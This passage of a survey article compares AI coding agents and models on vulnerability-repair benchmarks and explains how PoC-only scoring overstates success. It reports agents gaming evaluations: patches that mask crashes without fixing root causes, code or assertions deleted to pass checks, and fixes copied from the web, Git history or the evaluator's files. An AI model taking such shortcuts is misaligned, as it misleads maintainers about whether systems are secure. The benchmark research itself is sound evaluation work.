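| PatchEval | OpenCode | 87.8% | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| PatchEval | EviRepair | 89.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest of the three models at 27 billion parameters, did better on both benchmarks in EviRepair than GLM-5.2 did in Codex or OpenCode. Qwen was the weakest model in Codex but beat GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks in OpenCode, although Shi and colleagues describe it as the weakest in both of these general-purpose scaffolds. The models come from different families, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

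On SEC-bench, EviRepair narrowed the gap between the best and worst models to 7 points, from 20 in Codex. AgenticRepair had the opposite effect. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, and Qwen3.8-27B may be much more capable than GPT-5-nano. EviRepair's design may also have helped, because a separate agent reruns the evidence and checks that it is consistent before patching begins, which could catch a small model's mistakes early. However, on PatchEval the gap was about the same in EviRepair as in Codex.

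Other comparisons within one agent also give mixed results. In *BountyBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort and its smaller o4-mini, both running in the Codex agent, each fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities when given three attempts. *PatchEval* (2026) reports that, in Codex on the same 230 tasks with improved tests, GPT-5.5 repaired 187 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller tier, repaired 185. But in *P2Patch*, models from different vendors differed widely under identical rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small tier, produced accepted repairs for 98 of 101 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6-luna for 66.

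Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that scaffolds matter most. The Georgia Tech group tried ten combinations of five models and four agents on 63 crashes, and read all 630 patches by hand. The best combination repaired about 45 crashes correctly and the weakest about 36. Changing the model usually made more difference than changing the agent, which typically shifted the total by only a few patches. The four agents were mature commercial products, and all received the same error messages and up to three attempts, so a better scaffold had less to add. The models were also all from the top tiers, and the clearest jump was between generations, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

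Size tier may matter most when an agent has to find the flaw itself. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* covers agents that had to find and then fix 51 vulnerabilities, with three trials each. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 found 47 and fixed 42, while the smaller and slightly older Haiku 4.5 found 23 and fixed 16. Much of the difference was in how many flaws each model found, before either wrote a patch. In Codex, GPT-5.4-mini found only 30 but fixed 28 of them, a higher fix rate than Opus had. That rate probably overstates how well mini repairs flaws, because the ones it missed may have been harder to fix as well as harder to find.

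## PatchBench: eleven agents tested with more than one exploit

Many comparisons of agents scored patches mainly by rerunning the original PoC. By September 2026, scores on this test were close to the maximum. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks in tests by Shen and colleagues, but they doubted that it had really repaired that many. About a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the maintainers' fix, so the models may have been recalling answers. Most of Codex's patches also edited functions named in the crash report, even when the underlying error was elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder and to test each patch with many inputs instead of one.

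### Memorized patches

A search for exact copies of the maintainers' fixes would miss many memorized patches. For a bug in the OpenEXR image library, Codex added the same check as the maintainers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a loop limit.

To find near-copies, Shen and colleagues adapted CodeBLEU into a score called DiffBLEU:

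$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,B + 0.3\,B_w + 0.2\,M_{\text{syntax}} + 0.2\,M_{\text{data}}$$

The four terms come from CodeBLEU, but $B$ and $B_w$ compare only the changed lines, and the other two compare the surrounding code. Before comparing the changed lines, the tool deletes comments, replaces numbers and text strings with placeholders, and labels each token as added or removed.

The researchers count a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. The surrounding code contributes at most 0.4 to the score, so a patch can't pass the threshold on that code alone. This avoids the problem that gave unrepaired functions high CodeBLEU scores. To set the threshold, three security researchers compared 100 generated patches with the human fixes. In a second set of 100, every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the human fix, compared with 1.1% of those below it.

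| Model | Memorized patches, model alone | Memorized patches, in an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

A model working alone received only the code the maintainers had changed and some related definitions, and it couldn't run anything. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents produce more memorized patches because they see more of the code, which helps the model recall the fix.

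A patch can resemble the known fix without having been memorized. Some flaws have one obvious repair, and two programmers fixing `add_bytes` independently might both write `if (count > len) return -1;`. Agents also tend to find correct repairs more often than a model alone, and correct repairs often resemble each other. Or an agent might find the fix in the project's files, because a copied Git history can include later commits, as Le and colleagues warn. DiffBLEU would also miss a memorized fix that was worded differently. The true share of memorized patches could therefore be above or below a quarter, but the risk of memorization makes SEC-bench scores a weak guide to how agents will handle new vulnerabilities.

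### A check in the wrong place

On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, but in 92 tasks the maintainers' fix was elsewhere. In 64% of those tasks, Codex's patch still changed a function on the stack and passed the PoC.

One example is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler turns a program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine runs. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler leaves up to 14 arguments in separate slots but packs 15 or more into an array, which the virtual machine then looks for.

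In some assignments, a keyword argument and the value being assigned take up two extra slots, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler set this limit correctly, but a later check used 14. The compiler therefore left 13 ordinary arguments unpacked, while the virtual machine counted 15 and expected an array. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have.

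The maintainers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash had occurred, to make sure the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash but left two problems:

- **Other routines are still exposed.** The virtual machine reads arguments in several places, and the agent protected only one. A similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds.
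- **The program can give wrong answers.** If the first argument happens to be a real array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list and continues with the wrong values, with no crash to alert anyone.

### How PatchBench works

Shen and colleagues started with ARVO, a collection of bugs that fuzzing had found in open-source C and C++ projects. Meta had drawn on the same collection for AutoPatchBench. They kept only flaws whose human fix was outside the crash stack. They also compared the functions on the call stack at the time of the crash, $F_c$, with those on the stack when the program first reached the code that needed fixing, $F_p$. The overlap between the two,

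$$\rho = \frac{|F_p \cap F_c|}{|F_p \cup F_c|},$$

could be no more than one half. In these tasks, an agent can't find the right place just by reading the crash report.

To make remembered fixes less useful, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project. They reversed the human fix to get an edit that restored the flaw, and searched for the newest version in which that edit still worked. They then rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the original fix no longer applied.

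DiffBLEU flagged at most 1.4% of the patches that three agents wrote for these altered tasks. This low rate doesn't prove the similar patches on SEC-bench came from memory, because PatchBench's flaws are also harder to locate. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which suggests the agents edited different places in the code than the reference fix did.

The researchers also checked every reference fix by hand and removed unrelated edits. In one case from the Skia graphics library, ARVO's recorded fix only changed how the test program interpreted its inputs, so the PoC stopped working but the flaw remained. After dropping such cases and any without working tests, they had 213 tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 types of weakness. Each agent received the code, the PoC, the sanitizer report and commands to build and run the program, but could not search the web.

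A patch counts as a solution only if it passes two sets of checks:

- **Security validation** uses extra inputs that trigger the same flaw. A fuzzer spent ten minutes exploring paths close to the original PoC's and found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. Ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing added a median of four. The patched program must process or reject all of these inputs without a sanitizer error.
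- **Semantic validation** uses harmless inputs from the same fuzzing. The patched program must process them without a sanitizer error and produce the same output as a copy with the reference fix. It must also pass every project test that this copy passes.

### Results

The table lists the agents in order of tasks solved. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are specialized systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition.

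| Agent | Model | Original PoC | Security validation | Semantic validation | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
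| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so the PoC pass rate overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. The extra crashing inputs account for about 17 percentage points of this gap, and semantic validation accounts for the other 21. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

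An agent can do better on semantic validation than on the original PoC because an unrepaired program may still work correctly on harmless inputs. Most semantic failures were wrong outputs or broken project tests. Few patches caused new memory errors.

The PoC pass rate also hid differences between models. In OpenHands, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were two points apart on the original PoC but 16 points apart on tasks solved. GPT-5 had the fourth-highest PoC pass rate but ranked eighth on tasks solved.

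Stricter checks also lowered Meta's results in April 2025. The models stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but their patches also survived fuzzing and a comparison with the human fix in only 5% to 11% of cases. Agents have probably improved a great deal since then, although PatchBench and Meta's trial used different bugs and checks. Meta's models could also edit only functions on the crash stack, and the cause was often elsewhere.

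### Newer models did better than older ones

OpenHands ran six models, so its results allow a comparison of models on the same scaffold. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's smaller tier, solved 94 tasks, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 22 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 124 tasks and GPT-5 solved 90. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 102, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and from a smaller tier, solved 81.

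The newer model outperformed the older one in all three pairs, even in the pair where it was from the smaller tier. However, no pair compares two sizes from the same generation, so PatchBench can't isolate the effect of size.

The newer models improved in different ways. Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped more crashes than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the patches that stopped the crash passed the remaining checks at about the same rate (57% for Flash and 55% for Pro). GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both stopped nearly every crash, but 59% of Sol's crash-stopping patches passed the remaining checks, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

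The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of tasks in Codex and 58.2% in OpenHands, but 42.7% in Buttercup and 29.6% in RoboDuck. That 30-point range is slightly wider than the 27-point range among the six models tested in OpenHands.

Shen and colleagues trace many of the specialized systems' failures to their design. RoboDuck ends the run if a patch doesn't apply and no earlier patch is available, and it lets the model give up when it isn't confident. Buttercup wrote no patch in 23.5% of tasks because its search tool failed to find the relevant code. One component of Atlantis can edit only one function at a time. Such restrictions may have helped the weaker models of 2025, but they can prevent stronger models from exploring the code.

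### Spending more per task

Each agent could spend up to $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once. Shen and colleagues then raised the limit to $25 for three agents. Codex went from 59.2% to 61.5%, Claude Code from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. Codex made no further gains after $15.

Raising the budget fivefold added about two points. Codex had reached the $5 limit in only 6.6% of tasks, so few runs had been short of money. In most cases, agents probably stop because the PoC no longer crashes the program, so a larger budget doesn't help.

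### Why patches failed after stopping the crash

Codex stopped the original PoC but failed a later check in 81 tasks. In 41 of them, it had added a check or other local fix that was too narrow, much like Patch A in the `add_bytes` example. The same was true of 47 of Claude Code's 87 failures of this kind, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For example, in the chemistry toolkit RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where the program overflowed it, but other inputs could still carry the same malformed values into different arrays.

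In the second pattern, the agent misunderstands where the error began and writes a patch that stops every known crash but changes what the program does. Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, had a loop that skipped some faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but made the program return the wrong number of faces.

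Some agents removed the code that crashed, as Patch B does. This can be correct, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the agent deletes the second call. But in nDPI, a tool for analyzing network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Meta had noticed that models were more likely to disable or delete code when asked to try again in the same conversation.

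Less often, agents added a check that was too broad, so the program rejected valid inputs as well as dangerous ones.

Without the comparison of outputs to catch these errors, the average share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 points higher. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this check, and the researchers read them and found that all 18 were wrong. So there is no sign that the comparison rejected good patches from Codex just for working differently from the reference fix.

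Some patches passed every check but left part of the underlying flaw in place. A manual review found this in 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches and 6.8% of Atlantis's. Rejecting those patches would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate on a different benchmark, where an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete.

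### Newer models and broader tests

SecProbe also shows how much a score depends on the task. Its 353 tasks use programs that a team of agents wrote and deliberately made vulnerable. The agent being tested isn't told where the flaws are, and must fix several without breaking the program. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25% to 26%, depending on the scaffold. The best model, GLM-5.3, passed 28%. GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4 stayed below 12%, but GPT-5.4-mini is older as well as smaller than Sol, so its low score can't be attributed to size alone.

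By contrast, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 84% of vulnerabilities on PatchEval, where the agent receives a description of the flaw. The same model's scores range from about 26% to 97% across the four benchmarks. This difference is much larger than the gap between any two models in OpenHands on PatchBench.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real projects in November. For each of the 250 tasks, the researchers took an open-source project that had a known vulnerability and inserted new ones. The agent is told what the software does and what kind of attacker to expect, but not the type, number or location of the flaws. It has one hour and no internet access. A patch must block the exploits and pass the functional tests, and the researchers made sure that the published fix for the original vulnerability would not pass.

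Remembering a published fix can mislead an agent in such a test. Collinear AI (2026), the company behind the benchmark, described a task from the benchmark's first version about how a program cancels access tokens. Three of the four leading agents repaired the publicly documented flaws but missed a newly added one. Relying on a remembered fix could explain this, but the agents may also have just overlooked the new flaw.

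The table gives the November results. Each agent had four independent attempts per task. The third column is the average success rate of a single attempt, and the fourth is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Scaffold | One attempt | Any of four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
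| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 47.3% | 64.4% | $0.43 |
| Mistral Large 4 | OpenCode | 45.6% | 60.4% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 45.4% | 64.8% | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |
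| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller tier, beat six of the seven other models in OpenCode, including the top-tier Qwen 3.8 Max. Four attempts with it cost about $0.16 and solved more tasks than one $1.85 attempt with Claude Opus 5.5. Repeated attempts helped far more here than a larger budget did on PatchBench. However, this benchmark has tests that can identify a successful patch, and a maintainer may not have such tests.

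Google DeepMind lists higher scores for two newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon (71.0%) and Gemini 4 Neon (70.7%). It lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 66.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.0%. However, Google's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are three to four points higher than those Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report, so a lead of that size may not show that one model is better than another.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) compares size tiers more directly, running every model in the same simple scaffold. It combines 56 patching tasks, which use hidden inputs to test whether the program behaves like the maintainers' fixed version, with 60 tasks that require finding a crashing input. Small models scored close to large ones on the combined tasks. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3% at $0.13 per task, while the larger GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% at $1.34. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.6% and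 GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3%. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and the combined score may hide a difference in patching.

Refusals can affect these scores more than model size does. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5%. A second entry for Opus 5.5, labeled "CVP", scored 74.6%, probably because the model refused fewer tasks in that configuration.

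## Three Claude models measured by maintainers' own tests

PatchBench checks whether a patched program still works by comparing its output with that of a correctly repaired copy. Le and colleagues instead used tests that the maintainers had added with their own fixes. In October 2026, they reported that Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof of concept (PoC) for 90% of 112 past bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only 61%.

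### The bugs and the four checks

The bugs come from 84 open-source projects. Sixty-two of the bugs are in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. The researchers chose projects that build and run their tests in under half an hour, and kept a bug only if the maintainers' fix added or substantially changed a test. These rules favor well-maintained projects, so the scores may not apply to neglected ones.

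Each patch goes through four checks. The project must build, the PoC must no longer trigger the flaw, and the existing regression tests must pass. The evaluator then adds the developer's test and runs the tests again. The researchers first ran the maintainers' own patches through the same checks and dropped any bug whose patch failed.

Sonnet 4.0, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 all ran in OpenCode with the same prompts. Each agent got a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the proof of concept (PoC). It had 30 minutes per bug and no internet access.

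### Two patches for one PHP bug

PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one, but in one version of PHP it crashed.

The code gives each endpoint a number for its type, with 5 for a decimal, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either number is 6 or more, it adds the two to check whether both endpoints are strings. Two strings add up to 12, so if the sum is below 12, the code assumes that one endpoint is a number and treats both as numbers. But a decimal and an array also add up to 12, so PHP treated this pair as two strings, used the decimal as the address of some text, and crashed.

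Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty array. That is probably a mistake, because the call that crashes in the maintainers' test is `range(9.9, '0')`, and PHP's *Backward Incompatible Changes*, the notes for version 8.3, say that `range()` rejects arrays with an error. PHP probably reuses the number 7 to mark a string that contains a single digit. The difference matters because `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call. According to a design proposal on PHP's wiki, PHP normally reads both endpoints as numbers when one is a digit in quotes.

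The maintainers' patch checks each type separately instead of adding the types together, so the call now returns the right ten numbers. The other patch, from an automated repair tool, keeps the faulty sum and adds a check just before the unsafe read that raises an error if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash, but only the maintainers' patch passes the developer's test, which expects the exact list of ten numbers.

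Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will think the problem is solved. The PHP patch is less harmful than that because it rejects only calls that would otherwise have read memory unsafely, so every call that worked before still works. It makes the function safe but leaves a documented feature unusable. A patch can therefore fail a developer's test because it is incomplete, even if the program is no longer open to attack.

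### Results for the three models

The gap in the table is the PoC pass rate minus the developer's-test pass rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Original PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test | Gap | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 33.9 | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 36.6 | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
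| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 29.5 | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The regression tests barely separated good patches from bad ones, because nearly every patch passed them, including most of those that failed the developer's test.

Le and colleagues conclude that the models "improved much faster at suppressing benchmark symptoms" than at writing patches that pass the developer's test, but this fits only the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, where the PoC score rose by eight bugs and the developer's-test score by five. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the developer's-test score rose more, by 14 bugs compared with six for the PoC score. Over both steps, the PoC score rose by 12.5 percentage points and the developer's-test score by 17.

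One way of counting, by the percentage drop in failures, supports their conclusion. Sonnet 4.0 failed the PoC check on only 25 bugs, which left less room to improve there. Opus 4.7 cut those failures by 56%, to 11, but cut failures on the developer's test by only 30%, from 63 to 44. A benchmark that runs only the PoC would therefore make the problem look closer to solved than it is.

But among patches that stop the PoC, the share that fail the developer's test stayed the same between the two Sonnets and then fell from 43% to 33%. That share should have grown if newer models were mainly getting better at symptom fixes, so the results don't support that stronger claim.

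Each model ran only once, so small differences may be noise. The five-bug gain between the two Sonnets on the developer's test is not statistically significant, regardless of which bugs each model fixed. The 19-bug gain from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 is more convincing, with a simple 95% interval for the gain of about 4 to 30 percentage points.

The larger size tier may not fully explain the jump at Opus 4.7, because the model is also newer than Sonnet 4.5 and may have been trained differently. To separate these effects, researchers would at least need to test a Sonnet and an Opus from the same generation on these bugs.

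Memorized patches could also explain part of the jump. All the fixes were public, and a newer model has probably seen more of them in training. Le and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their main finding, because a model that recalled the maintainers' fixes should do well on the maintainers' tests. That is a good reason to think the models didn't recall most of the fixes. But by the same logic, a model that recalled a few more of them would gain most on the maintainers' tests, which is where Opus 4.7 gained most.

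### How the setup changes the scores

In two other experiments, Le and colleagues used only Sonnet 4.0 and changed the information they gave the agent. In the first, they added the scripts for building and testing each project to the prompt. In the second, they kept those scripts and added the PoC.

| Bugs | Information added | Original PoC | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25) | Build and test instructions | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
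| Go (62) | Build and test instructions | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Rust (25) | Build and test instructions | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Go (62) | PoC as readable source code | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| C/C++ (25) | PoC as an input file | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Build instructions raised the PoC pass rate by 20 points in C and C++ and made little difference elsewhere. This is probably because C and C++ projects build in many different ways, while nearly all Go and Rust projects use the same few standard commands. An agent that can't work out how to build a project can't test its patch. However, the 20-point gain is a difference of only five bugs, with one run of each setup, so it could be due to chance.

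The effect of a readable PoC is much clearer in Go, where agents repaired 16 more bugs when they had one. A short Go program shows which function fails and how someone would call it, while a malformed input file shows only that something goes wrong. The C and C++ agents also already had a sanitizer report that pointed to the crash. The Go agents received the same program that the evaluator used to score them, which gave them an advantage that has little to do with understanding the bug.

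Most of that gain disappeared under the stricter score. The readable PoC helped the agent stop 16 more exploits but pass only four more developer's tests. Showing Sonnet 4.0 the PoC raised its PoC score in Go by 26 points, twice the gain from switching to Opus 4.7 across all three languages. On the developer's test, switching models added 17 points and showing the PoC added only 6.5. Someone comparing models by PoC pass rate could therefore easily mistake the effect of a helpful prompt for that of a better model.

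The scaffold can still make a large difference to the stricter score. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested two models in three repair systems on 209 C and C++ vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the existing tests, the PoC and the developer's test in 50.1% of attempts in PatchAgent, a specialized repair agent, and in 19.6% in SWE-agent. Replacing Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 in PatchAgent lowered the rate only to 44.5%.

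Their results also suggest that the gap between the two scores is not particular to Claude or OpenCode. Across all six combinations of model and system, 42% of the patches that passed the PoC and regression tests failed the developer's test. The share was between 32% and 50% in every combination.

### Leaked answers and correct patches marked wrong

Le and colleagues also looked at individual runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, some of them with the usual protections deliberately removed. They found three ways in which an agent could get the answer without working it out:

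- **Web search.** An agent with internet access found the maintainers' fix online within its first four tool calls, and later cited the page in its summary.
- **Project history.** An agent with the full Git history looked up an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line. A human developer might well do the same, but the benchmark then measures searching more than repair.
- **The evaluator's files.** An agent that could read the files used for scoring found the maintainers' patch there, and its own edits were identical.

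The developer's test does not protect against this. The first two patches passed both that test and the PoC check, and a copied fix is more likely than most patches to pass the test that came with the original. The main experiments removed the Git history, hid the evaluator's files and blocked the internet.

Many other benchmarks take fewer precautions. Le and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that SEC-bench and several others keep each project's full Git history. Unless the people running those tests remove the history, some scores may count fixes copied from it. Two of the 13 keep agents off the internet by limiting their tools, but none blocks access at the network level.

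Other faults in the setup made good patches fail. In one run, the agent wrote a correct patch and updated a test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test file, so the evaluator could not add their test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore such files before scoring. In one full run, such clashes occurred in about 32% of cases, so a benchmark that does not correct for them could badly underrate agents that write tests.

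Another problem was that Claude Code tried to use a smaller model to check that each command was safe before running it, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. Every command waited about two minutes for a reply that never came, so 15 commands would use up a 30-minute limit. The delay affected large projects most because they need the most commands, and this made it look as if the model had struggled with difficult code.

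In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) suggests that people choosing a repair tool ask the vendor whether the agent had access to the internet or the Git history during testing, what the prompt told it about building the code, and how the test counted timeouts.

### When a developer's test rejects a good patch

A vulnerability can have more than one correct fix, but maintainers write their tests with only their own fix in mind. Some of the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the maintainer's test may therefore be good repairs.

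This has happened on other benchmarks. In July 2026, PatchEval's developers revised their tests because some tests, which were adapted from the projects' own, were too closely tied to one way of fixing the bug. Five of Gatti Pinheiro's security tests had the same fault, though a model had written those.

Yu and colleagues' examples show how strict maintainers' tests can be. A test for Exiv2 requires a particular exit code and exact output, and one for the libxml2 library requires a specific error message. A patch that safely rejects a malformed file with different wording would fail such a test. The PHP test is fairer because it checks a result that PHP's users rely on.

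Yu and colleagues read all 1,250 patches that had failed a developer's test and judged that 54% violated the program's specification, 41% missed the root cause and 4% used poor coding practice. This suggests that most of the rejections were deserved, but they had no category for valid alternative repairs. They also counted a patch as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the maintainers' patch, which a good repair can also do.

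For 28% of the vulnerabilities, none of the 30 attempts by different models and systems passed the developer's test, although at least one passed the PoC and regression tests. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that some vulnerabilities are inherently harder to repair. It could also mean that some tests accept only the maintainers' solution.

Le and colleagues' study may be more exposed to this problem. Yu and colleagues left out fixes that added new features, because a developer's test might then check for something that no other patch would include. Le and colleagues describe no such filter. If a maintainer's fix adds a new function and the test calls it by name, any repair without that function will fail, however good it is. This could partly explain why the Go agents with a readable PoC stopped 95% of the exploits but passed only 48% of the developer's tests. Reading the 29 patches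 that stopped the exploit but failed the developer's test would show whether it does.

Developers' tests also accept some faulty patches. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that had passed and found that 10% got around a check without repairing the flaw, for example by deleting the assertion that had failed or reserving far more memory than the program needed. In *SWE-ABS*, a separate group (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stricter tests for a well-known benchmark of ordinary bugs. These rejected 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and the top agent fell to fifth place.

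Le and colleagues treat the developer's-test score as a lower bound on patch quality, but it isn't a strict one because the tests are lenient. If 10% of Opus 4.7's passing patches had also worked around a check, about seven of the 68 would be wrong. The maintainers' own fixes aren't a perfect standard either, since PatchEval's developers warn that some may not fully stop the stronger exploits in their revised benchmark.

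## The 1Password study of 6,080 patches and the dispute over it

Every agent in Le and colleagues' tests got a description of the real bug. Developers often have worse information, such as a mistaken guess about the cause. In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a study that varied how much a model was told and how much of it was true. In that study, 26% of the patches closed the vulnerability without side effects. The security consultancy Trail of Bits reviewed the study and counted 86% of patches as blocking the exploit. The two figures are compatible because they cover different sets of patches and score them differently.

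### How the study worked

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. It was the first study from Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research team. They chose six serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software:

- a flaw in an operating-system kernel that gives a local user more privileges than they should have
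- a flaw in a web browser that makes it use memory it has already released
- four flaws that let an attacker run code, in a message broker, a mail server, a framework for AI applications and a command-line coding assistant

All six flaws became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the researchers chose recent flaws to avoid patches the models had memorized. They also required each official fix to change several files, functions or code paths, so the results provide little evidence about simple repairs.

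The models worked in three ways. They wrote a patch in one go, revised it with help from an automatic validator, or explored the project freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers also wrote nine prompts that imitated different developers. The prompts varied in tone, instructions and tool output, and in how complete and correct their information was. Some steered the model toward the wrong fix. With 20 attempts at each combination, this gave

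$$2 \text{ models} \times 6 \text{ vulnerabilities} \times 3 \text{ ways of working} \times 9 \text{ prompts} \times 20 = 6{,}480 \text{ patches}$$

The same two models did most of the grading. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it, working in a fresh session, and one from the other model. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. They also used disagreements between the grades to pick patches for human review. Finally, they ran an automatic check on the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had looked up the official fix. They excluded the 400 attempts it flagged, leaving 6,080.

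Mierczuk and colleagues say the study is not a contest between the two models. It also doesn't measure the effect of model size, since it includes no smaller model from either vendor.

### Results

The overall figures in the table come from 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The more detailed breakdown of the failures comes from eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* and a Japanese column, 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*.

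| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Closed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password reports as failures, apart from rounding. Many of these patches closed the route the supplied exploit used but missed a parallel route to the same flaw.

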